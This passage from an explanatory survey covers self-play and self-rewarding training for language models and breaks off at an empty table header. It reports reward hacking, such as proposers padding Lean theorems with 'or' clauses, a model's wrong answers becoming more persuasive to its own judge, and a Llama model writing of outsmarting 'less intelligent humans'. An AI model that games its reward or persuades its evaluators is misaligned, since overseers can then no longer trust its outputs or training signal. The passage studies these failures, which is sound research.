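In one ablation, Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained to test whether it has to learn. The model still wrote problems but got no reward for writing useful ones. The average score fell by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3.0 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks. In this experiment, a simple prompt that encouraged variety helped more than the reward for difficulty.

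Like the answer key in STaR, the executor checks only the answer. At one point the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. A few strange sentences don't establish that the model had that aim, but the reward would not have discouraged it from writing them.

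### R-Zero and SeRL: voting in place of an executor

An executor works only for problems that a program can check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the executor with a vote, so that a model could set itself mathematics problems in ordinary language. It used two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them alternately.

The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward before penalties is

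$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The Challenger earns a reward of 1 for a question when five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.6 when seven match, and nothing when all ten match. It loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and a program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions and is rewarded for matching the majority answer.

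This formula resembles the one in Absolute Zero, but a success rate of 50% there means that the solver was right half the time, while in R-Zero it means that half of the Solver's answers matched. Suppose a question asks for the area of a rectangle but leaves out one of the sides. If half of the Solver's answers are based on a square and the rest on various other shapes, the Challenger gets the full reward for a question with no answer. Huang and colleagues discard questions with fewer than three matching answers, partly because low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question, but the rectangle question would still pass this filter.

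The project page for *R-Zero* gives the average mathematics score after each round for two Qwen3 models:

| Stage | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Solver trained on an untrained Challenger's questions | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. For the larger model, almost half of it required no training of the Challenger, which agrees with the ablation in Absolute Zero.

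Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the four starting models they used for R-Zero. R-Zero scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points higher in mathematics with each model. But R-Zero trained the models on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained them on code, so the result doesn't show that a vote is a better check than an executor. The smallest differences also mean little, because the paper's figures for one model vary by up to a point between tables.

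*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with human seed data. The model starts with 500 human-written mathematics problems without their answers. During training, it writes new problems after seeing a mix of these and its own recent ones. Filters like those in Self-Instruct remove near-duplicates, and another filter removes problems on which the model's answers agree too much or too little. Without that last filter, training led to reward hacking.

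After three rounds of SeRL, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on 500 mathematics problems. A model trained on 7,500 human problems and their true answers reached 49.7%, but it had only one round of training. After one round of SeRL, with the same number of training steps, the Llama model scored 48.6%, and the model trained on true answers was ahead on four of the five mathematics benchmarks. The same was true with a Qwen model. Self-written problems and votes came close to human data when the amount of training was equal, and moved ahead on some tests only with more training.

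The section on agreement and confidence covers how a majority vote can reward a wrong answer and why voting often works anyway.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have "zero data" in their titles, meaning that nobody collected problems or answers for this stage of training. The systems still depend on three things that people supplied.

Pretraining contributes the most. The model can write programs and mathematics problems only because it has read many of them. The kind of text it has read also affects how much self-play helps. Before self-play, the coder version of Qwen scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics than the ordinary version, and afterwards it scored 0.7 points higher. The only difference between them was that the coder version had already been trained on more code.

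A Python executor determines the answer to every problem in Absolute Zero. This signal is fully external even though it involves no dataset, because the executor can correct the model on any program the model can write. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a similar system for training models to search for information. It uses no human-written questions or answers, but it relies on an external search environment, so the facts come from the documents the search returns.

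People also design the tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of code problem, wrote the prompts for each role, and decided what counts as a valid program. The average score fell by 3.0 points without induction tasks and by 3.5 with deduction tasks alone, in each case at least twice the loss from leaving the proposer untrained. The one example they supplied, a function that returns its input unchanged, probably mattered least, since they state that the model could have started without it.

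| Method | Source of the correct answers | What people supplied besides pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The model | 175 tasks with answers, filters |
| Instruction backtranslation | Human web text | 3,200 examples, the web text, filters |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Three task types, validity checks, one trivial example |
| R-Zero | The model's majority vote | Choice of mathematics, question format, filters |
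| SeRL | The model's majority vote | 500 problems without answers, filters |

In every row the model writes the new tasks or instructions. SeRL started from instruction-trained models, so it also benefited from the human preferences and demonstrations used to train them.

Whether self-play teaches a model anything that it couldn't already do with enough attempts is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

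### Do the problems keep getting harder?

R-Zero ran out of useful problems, although the appeal of self-play is that it might supply them indefinitely. Huang and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually got worse with further rounds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then declined sharply.

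The problems seem to get harder, at least at first. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system built on R-Zero's code that gives the solver a new set of questions every ten steps. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time and then recovers. The paper attributes the drops to harder questions, but unfamiliar questions or worse labels could produce the same accuracy curve, and in a system without an executor all three can occur together.

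Variety is the weaker point. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways a set of problems can look more varied than it is. First, a penalty on repetition within one batch doesn't stop the proposer from returning to the same kinds of problem in later rounds. Second, a penalty on similar wording doesn't detect differently worded problems that require the same reasoning, like the two poems about the sea in Self-Instruct. R-Zero's penalty has both weaknesses. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that in R-Zero runs with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the proposer's problems stopped becoming more varied in substance early in training, and the usual measures of word variety didn't detect this.

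Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested self-play with a very strict outside check, which one might expect to prevent this. Their models wrote and proved theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The goal was to solve as many problems as possible from a set of 3,323, mostly translated by software from human-written mathematics. They ran the training for much longer than earlier studies had.

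When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer learned to write statements that were hard for bad reasons. A proposer that never saw the unsolved problems produced many problems of suitable difficulty but gave no improvement over plain reinforcement learning on the 3,323 problems. A proposer that saw the unsolved problems did help, but over time its theorems became long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long.

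This is reward hacking by the proposer. Even a perfect proof checker can't stop it, because Lean checks only whether the solver has proved a statement, not whether the statement was worth proving.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, to fix this. The Guide, a copy of the starting model, scores each new problem on its relevance to an unsolved one and on how clearly it is worded. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. A problem solved in two of eight attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.75, provided it isn't among the easiest in its batch. The proposer gets 0.675 if the Guide scores that problem at 0.9, but only 0.15 if the problem is convoluted and the Guide scores it at 0.2.

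With the Guide, the proposer's problems stayed about the same length as the target problems, and the solver kept improving. The researchers estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the target problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this one is only slightly larger, at 1.6. Most of the advantage over plain reinforcement learning came from showing the proposer the unsolved problems, which came from people.

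They also found that after 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison heavily favours the small model, because its total includes every problem it solved at any point, with about 1,600 attempts at each, while the large model had four attempts per problem.

In these longer runs, an untrained proposer did worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no Guide. The solver learned to solve everything the fixed proposer tended to produce, so fewer useful problems were left. The small loss that Absolute Zero found from leaving the proposer untrained may therefore understate how much training the proposer matters over time.

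The solver can also stall the process. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with one common type of reinforcement learning, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it attempted a given problem. Its success rate on most problems was then either 0 or 1, and a reward like the one in Absolute Zero gives the proposer nothing in either case. The proposer had no signal to learn from, and the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

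The Guide required human work. The researchers read the problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. They also fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would answer in the right format. They kept the Guide fixed during training, but they think it would also need to learn for self-play to reach the hardest problems, because what makes a problem a useful stepping stone will change.

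*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a study that reached a more general version of this conclusion. Self-play lasted only if the system controlled which problems entered the training set and tied the reward to something real; otherwise it collapsed. Absolute Zero's executor meets the second condition, and the Lean experiments show why the first is a separate requirement.

Outside mathematics and code, both conditions are harder to meet. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that without an outside check the proposer cannot reliably estimate how difficult a task is for the solver, so its tasks may swing between far too easy and far too hard. It also predicts that proposers will favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. Wang and colleagues raised much the same concern about GPT-3 in 2022.

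## Models that judge their own answers for reward

R-Zero and SeRL could count votes because mathematics problems have short answers that a program can compare. Most requests to an assistant have no such answer. If a user asks how to raise a problem with a landlord, ten samples will give ten different texts, with no matching answers to count. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead had the model score its own answers, then trained it on those scores.

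Constitutional AI also turned a model's comparisons into a reward, but its reward model stayed fixed while the assistant changed. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, thought a fixed reward model would eventually limit the assistant, so they used the same weights to generate answers and judge them. Judging an answer is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes the method as the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive, because the reward changes with the model.

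### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on human-written answers and on examples of judging. They then ran this loop:

1. A model writes new prompts, in the manner of Self-Instruct.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
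4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the program discards the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

With the judging prompt, the model scores an answer by adding up points. An answer gets one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. A fourth point requires a clear, well-organized answer written as an assistant would write it, and a fifth requires expert knowledge and a close fit to the user's question. The model writes a short justification and then the total.

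The format of this prompt strongly affected how often the model agreed with human raters. Before any training on judging, the model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the raters 65.1% of the time with this prompt and 26.6% of the time with a prompt for choosing one of five quality levels. Random guessing would match the human order for half of the pairs, so the second prompt presumably produced many ties.

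The worst answers were also necessary. Training on the best ones alone did not help.

### The DPO loss

DPO adjusts the model's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where each answer's reward is

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

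- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the other one (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, usually a copy made before training began.
- The reward $\hat r(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets its scale.
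- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability that the winner is better. This is the same preference formula that RLHF uses for its reward model.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both rewards are 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser.

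The choice of $\beta$ controls how much the model must change to fit a label. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that value, raising $\sigma$ to 0.9 requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, compared with a factor of 9 at $\beta = 1$. Because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the larger factor requires a change of only about 4% per token for two answers of 300 tokens each.

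The loss does not depend on how much higher the winner scored. A pair with scores of 4.67 and 4.33 counts as much as a pair with scores of 5 and 1, even though the smaller gap could easily be noise. Constitutional AI's soft labels kept the distinction between slight and clear preferences.

### Results over three rounds

Yuan and colleagues count the model fine-tuned on human examples as the first of their three iterations, so only the second and third involved self-reward. The second used 3,964 preference pairs and the third 6,942.

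| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The final model had a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo than Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%) did.

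The model also became a better judge, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped, but little of the improvement came from self-reward. Agreement with human rankings was 65.1% before the model was trained on examples of judging. Training on those examples, which relied on human rankings, added 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarded rounds added 3.0.

MT-Bench scores for mathematics and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.6 points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also cite the scarcity of reasoning tasks in their seed data. The judging scale may have contributed, since it awards points for relevance, clarity and expertise but doesn't require the judge to check calculations.

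### How much of the gain is length

Over the same three iterations, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552 characters. Yuan and colleagues say that this may explain part of the higher win rate. Language models tend to prefer longer answers when they act as judges, and here one language model supplied the reward and another, GPT-4, judged the AlpacaEval answers. If both favour length, the benchmark can't detect that bias. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models, though length can also sway people.

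AlpacaEval now reports a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to reduce the influence of answer length. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and uses this win rate.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
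| Win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Average length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

After the first round, the ordinary win rate kept rising but the length-controlled win rate fell. The fall may be partly noise, because a starting model that should have been the same scored 22.1% in another run. Even so, the second and third rounds show no benefit beyond longer answers.

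A different way of choosing pairs gave a better result. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, treats answers with similar scores as equally good. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 5, the worst scores 3, and the researchers set the width of each tier to 40% of that range. The top tier then contains the answers that score at least 4.2, and the shortest becomes the winner. The bottom tier contains those that score at most 3.8, and the longest becomes the loser.

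With a narrower tier of 10%, four rounds of self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 25.5% to 35.5%, while the average length stayed close to 2,000 characters. So self-reward can improve answers without lengthening them. The rule for choosing pairs may not be the only reason for the gain, since the researchers also sampled seven answers per prompt and averaged 11 judgements of each, which makes the scores less noisy.

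Yuan and colleagues reported only the ordinary win rate for their 70-billion-parameter model, with no adjustment for answer length. Longer answers probably account for some of the rise from 9.94% to 20.44%, but the reported figures aren't enough to tell how much.

### What came from outside

The final model competed with systems that had learned from much larger sets of human labels or from stronger models. Self-reward replaced most of that data, though several outside signals remained:

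- People wrote the 3,200 instructions and answers used for the first fine-tuning. They came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and the researchers took only answers that human raters had ranked highest.
- Human rankings filtered the 1,630 examples of judging. The model wrote the justifications and scores itself, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human raters. STaR used its answer key in much the same way.
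- A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts and stayed fixed throughout. Meta had trained it on more than a million human annotations.
- Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each DPO run. It compared answers from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on 253 prompts.

Two of these may be unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues report that the newly trained model could also write the prompts, and that the method works without the judging examples, though less well. Claude 2's role is easier to overlook. It scored higher on AlpacaEval than the model did in its first two iterations, and using it to choose checkpoints could stop training before the model began to exploit its own judge.

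### Judging the judgements

In the original method, the preference pairs contain answers, not judgements, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argues that this is why the gains run out. Once the generator has learned whatever the judge can recognize, further training either achieves nothing or teaches the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes. The five-point scale makes this worse because, as answers improve, more of them score close to 5 and the judge has less room to distinguish between them.

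To improve the model's judging, "Meta-Rewarding Language Models" gives it a third role, meta-judge, alongside answering and judging. The meta-judge compares two judgements of the same answer and decides which follows the scoring rules more accurately. The judge scores each answer 11 times, and for each prompt the procedure picks the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. A program converts the wins into Elo scores, and the best and worst judgements become a preference pair. DPO then trains the model on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers.

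After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate reached 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without a meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore didn't require the meta-judge.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker still. On 170 pairs of answers, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% without the meta-judge, a difference of about eight pairs. The original Llama model, with no training in judging, agreed 56.0% of the time. When each judge picked the best and worst of its own answers and GPT-4 checked the choice, the two methods were almost equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

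Meanwhile the meta-judge became more biased towards high scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63.0% of the time at first and 97.7% after one round of training. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, so the remedy worsened the crowding at the top of the scale. The researchers trained the model as a judge only in the first two rounds and trained it only on answers in the last two.

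Adding a meta-judge doesn't add information about which answers are good, because it has the same weights as the judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), lists shared biases, cost and sensitivity to prompt wording among the unsolved problems of meta-judging.

### Two reward signals in one model

A model trained with DPO provides two ways to rate an answer. The model can write a judgement, or a program can compute the answer's DPO reward, $\hat r(y)$. If both reflect what the model has learned about quality, both ratings should usually be higher for the same answer.

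In self-rewarding runs on Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues found that the model's written judgements and the implicit reward learned through DPO disagreed on 48% to 52% of preference pairs, about as often as they would by chance. They even disagreed on about half of the pairs from the preceding round, although DPO had just fitted the implicit reward to the old labels for those pairs, so the new judge was in effect contradicting many judgements made one round earlier. On RewardBench, which consists of answer pairs with known labels, this model's written judgements were right only about 50% of the time and those of Mistral-7B-Instruct about 60%, so much of the training data must have been close to random.

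To remedy this, the team trains on a pair only if both signals prefer the same answer, and adds a penalty that pulls the two signals towards agreement whenever one of them is confident. To reduce other biases, the team averages scores across four versions of the judging prompt and subtracts points for length. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. The weaker Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with the 15.9% it reached with a separate reward model trained on outside preference data.

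On RewardBench, the labels on pairs where the two signals agreed were also more accurate than the labels from either signal alone, so agreement was some evidence of quality. But the check is still internal, because both signals come from the same weights. If both favour confident-sounding answers, they will agree on the wrong answer when it sounds more confident. The team took the prompts from the Alpaca dataset instead of having the model write them.

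### Judging mathematics step by step

A single score is a poor reward for a long calculation, where one wrong line can spoil the result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested GPT-4o as a judge of mathematics. It agreed with human raters 32% of the time when scoring whole solutions and 88% of the time when comparing two candidates for the next step. Chance agreement is higher for comparisons because they have only two outcomes, but GPT-4o was also more consistent with itself when comparing steps (84%) than when scoring solutions (72%).

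In this method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares each with the others. The candidate with the most wins becomes the preferred step, the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step, and the solution continues from the preferred one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, in which both steps continue the same partial solution.

The researchers ran three rounds on two Qwen2.5-Math models and compared the results with ordinary self-rewarding.

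| Model and method | Before self-reward | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole answers | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72 billion parameters, whole answers | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72 billion parameters, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

These are averages over six benchmarks, two of which are very small (AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40). For the larger model, eight more correct answers on those 70 problems account for about four fifths of the average gain. On the other four benchmarks, judging single steps still produced larger gains than judging whole answers, but the difference is smaller than the six-benchmark averages suggest. The larger model gained 1.3 points on average when it judged single steps and 0.2 when it judged whole answers, and the smaller model gained 2.6 and 0.9.

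The models' skill at judging came from outside sources. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions. They used it to find pairs of good and bad steps, had OpenAI's o1 write a judgement of each pair, and kept the judgements that agreed with the reward model's ratings. Fine-tuning on about 4,200 of these raised the smaller model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8% and the larger model's from 73.4% to 95.6%. Three rounds of self-reward then made the models somewhat better at solving problems but left their accuracy as judges almost unchanged, at 92.2% and 95.6%.

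The length bias may have reappeared as longer individual steps. On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the larger model's steps became more than 50% longer, but it used a third fewer of them, so its solutions stayed about the same length.

### Wrong answers that persuade the judge

A model's win rate can rise because its answers become more persuasive, even if they are no better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured persuasiveness and correctness separately by using problems with known answers and hiding the answer key from the judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, accepted or rejected its own answers, and was trained with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

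Length can't explain this, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were on average shorter than before. A panel of three other models from different families, all of which had to approve an answer, also accepted more of the wrong answers, 44% before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with the answer key and kept everything else the same, the approval rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

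Accuracy was so low because the experiment made the model answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason normally, it got about 84% right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was about 9 points instead of 74. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, since those are the only ones a judge can wrongly approve. The danger is greatest on tasks where the model is usually wrong, which are also the tasks where a trainer would most want it to improve.

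When asked to recompute the solution and compare, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, apparently because seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When it had to commit to its own answer before considering the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. Using this version of the judge as the training reward prevented the inflation. But the judge could solve about 93% of the problems, while the generator, which was not allowed to reason, solved a fifth. A judge without this advantage would make more of the same mistakes as the generator.

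### What anchors newer judges

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places self-trained judges between human evaluation and rewards that need no human evaluation. It argues that each method's place depends on the evidence that still grounds its judge.

Training on human labels is the most direct way to tie a model's judgements to an outside standard. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write judgements of answer pairs with known labels. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on the judgements that reached the right verdict with the two answers in either order. For the pairs GPT-4o got wrong, they sampled judgements from their own model and used DPO to favour the correct ones. The resulting judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the standard instruction-trained model of the same size.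 The team then used the judge to label training data for a different model, so this is not self-reward.

Self-Taught Evaluators, a method covered in the same survey, replaces human labels with pairs of answers in which one is deliberately made worse. The model judges each pair and is then trained on the reasoning that led it to pick the intended winner. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 90.0, while an ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 84.0. The labels are reliable only if the intended loser is actually worse, and deliberately inserted flaws may differ from those in real answers.

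In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), a small model ranks its own answers, using one answer per prompt from a stronger teacher model as a reference. This uses the teacher model less than having it score every answer, but it makes the method partly distillation.

Rubrics, or written lists of criteria, narrow the judge's task. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, critiques its own answers against rubrics during training. A rubric constrains the judge more when its criteria are specific. "The answer gives the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C" supplies the fact to check, while "the answer is clear" leaves the judgment entirely to the model, as the five-point scale did.

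Developers also have to decide whether the judge should change during training. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a frozen judge with one that updates along with the generator. It hypothesizes that the frozen judge may make training more stable, even if it is weaker, because mistakes the generator learns can't spread to the reward.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alternates between training a generator, which writes mathematical proofs, and a verifier, a language model that looks for errors in them. Checking only the final answer is not enough for proofs. A second check, called meta-verification, tests whether the errors the verifier reports are real, which greatly reduces the number of invented ones. Training rewards the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting it. As the generator improves and its proofs become harder to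 check, the system uses more computation for verification and trains the verifier further on the resulting labels, without human annotation.

This meta-verifier has a more definite task than the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, because an alleged error is at a particular place in the proof and can be checked there. But the verifier is still a language model, so its acceptance of a proof does not carry the guarantee that Lean's does. Extra verification can correct mistakes that the verifier makes only some of the time, but if it misses the same error on every attempt, the faulty proof enters the training data labeled as correct.

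## Agreement and confidence as a reward

A model can also reward itself without writing a judgement. The reward can come from a vote among its own answers, or from its confidence, as measured by the probabilities it gave its own tokens. R-Zero and SeRL use voting on model-written problems, but most other work uses problems written by people, without the answer key.

### From a majority vote to a reward

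A majority vote is often right when a single sample is wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The STaR team had suggested using the majority answer in place of an answer key, and Huang, Gu and colleagues did so in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). People supplied the questions, and the model answered each one several times with written reasoning. A program treated the most common answer as the label and kept the solutions that ended in it. Fine-tuning on these solutions improved the model.

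Such methods usually ran for only a round or so, with labels that stayed fixed during training, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, point out. Their own method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), takes a new vote at every step of reinforcement learning, so the labels change with the model. At each step, the model writes 32 responses to each of 16 problems. A program finds the most common final answer to each problem, $y_{\text{majority}}$, and gives each response $y$ the reward

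$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then compares each reward with the average reward of the other 31 responses. If 20 responses agree, each of them scores 1, which is 0.39 above the average of 19/31, and becomes more likely. Each of the other 12 scores 0, which is below the average of 20/31, and becomes less likely. Once all 32 agree, no response scores above the average, so the problem no longer provides a training signal.

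Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on recent mathematics competitions. SRT roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak with each training set. When training on two of the sets, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers. When training on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance achieved with the true answers.

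Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues developed at about the same time, applies the same reward to the test questions. It adapts the model to that test without using the correct answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on 500 competition problems from 66.4% to 85.2%, with 64 samples per problem. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on test questions, but found only limited gains over a majority vote by the untrained model.

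### Two questions, one lost answer

Voting doesn't tell the model anything about a question that wasn't already in its samples. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does to a single question. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best response to the reward is to change this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

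where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. The majority answer gains by a constant factor relative to its rivals, whether it is right or wrong. A real training step goes only part of the way, but repeated steps lead to the same place.

Suppose 60% of the model's samples give the right answer to question A. On question B, 30% give the right answer and 70% give one wrong answer. If the vote always picks the more common answer and the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 4, the share of right answers changes like this:

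| | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| After one full update | 86% | 10% | 48% |
| After two full updates | 96% | 3% | 49% |
| Full convergence | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average rises by five points, but after full convergence the model never answers B correctly, however many samples are drawn. Before training, five samples had an 83% chance of including a right answer. If training on one question didn't affect the others, accuracy could rise only to the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start.

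He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward instead of a vote. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, another method from 2025, uses a confidence reward called self-certainty. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the reward is

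$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08, regardless of which token has the 97%.

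Self-certainty needs no final answer, so it can serve as a reward for essays and letters, not just calculations. It also rewards confidence in routine words that have little to do with whether the response is correct.

Other methods reward low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) or the probability of the whole response. The second reward favors short responses. If each token has a probability of 90%, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.003%. In tests by He and colleagues, models trained on this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers. Models trained to reduce entropy repeated themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained on voting or self-certainty also failed, but more gradually.

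### The collapse

Early in training, votes can work about as well as correct answers as a source of reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, voting at first matched or beat correct answers on three competition benchmarks. But accuracy later fell in nearly all of the settings they tried, and their most stable settings only delayed the drop. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall on science problems.

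| Source | Model | Training problems | Outcome with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
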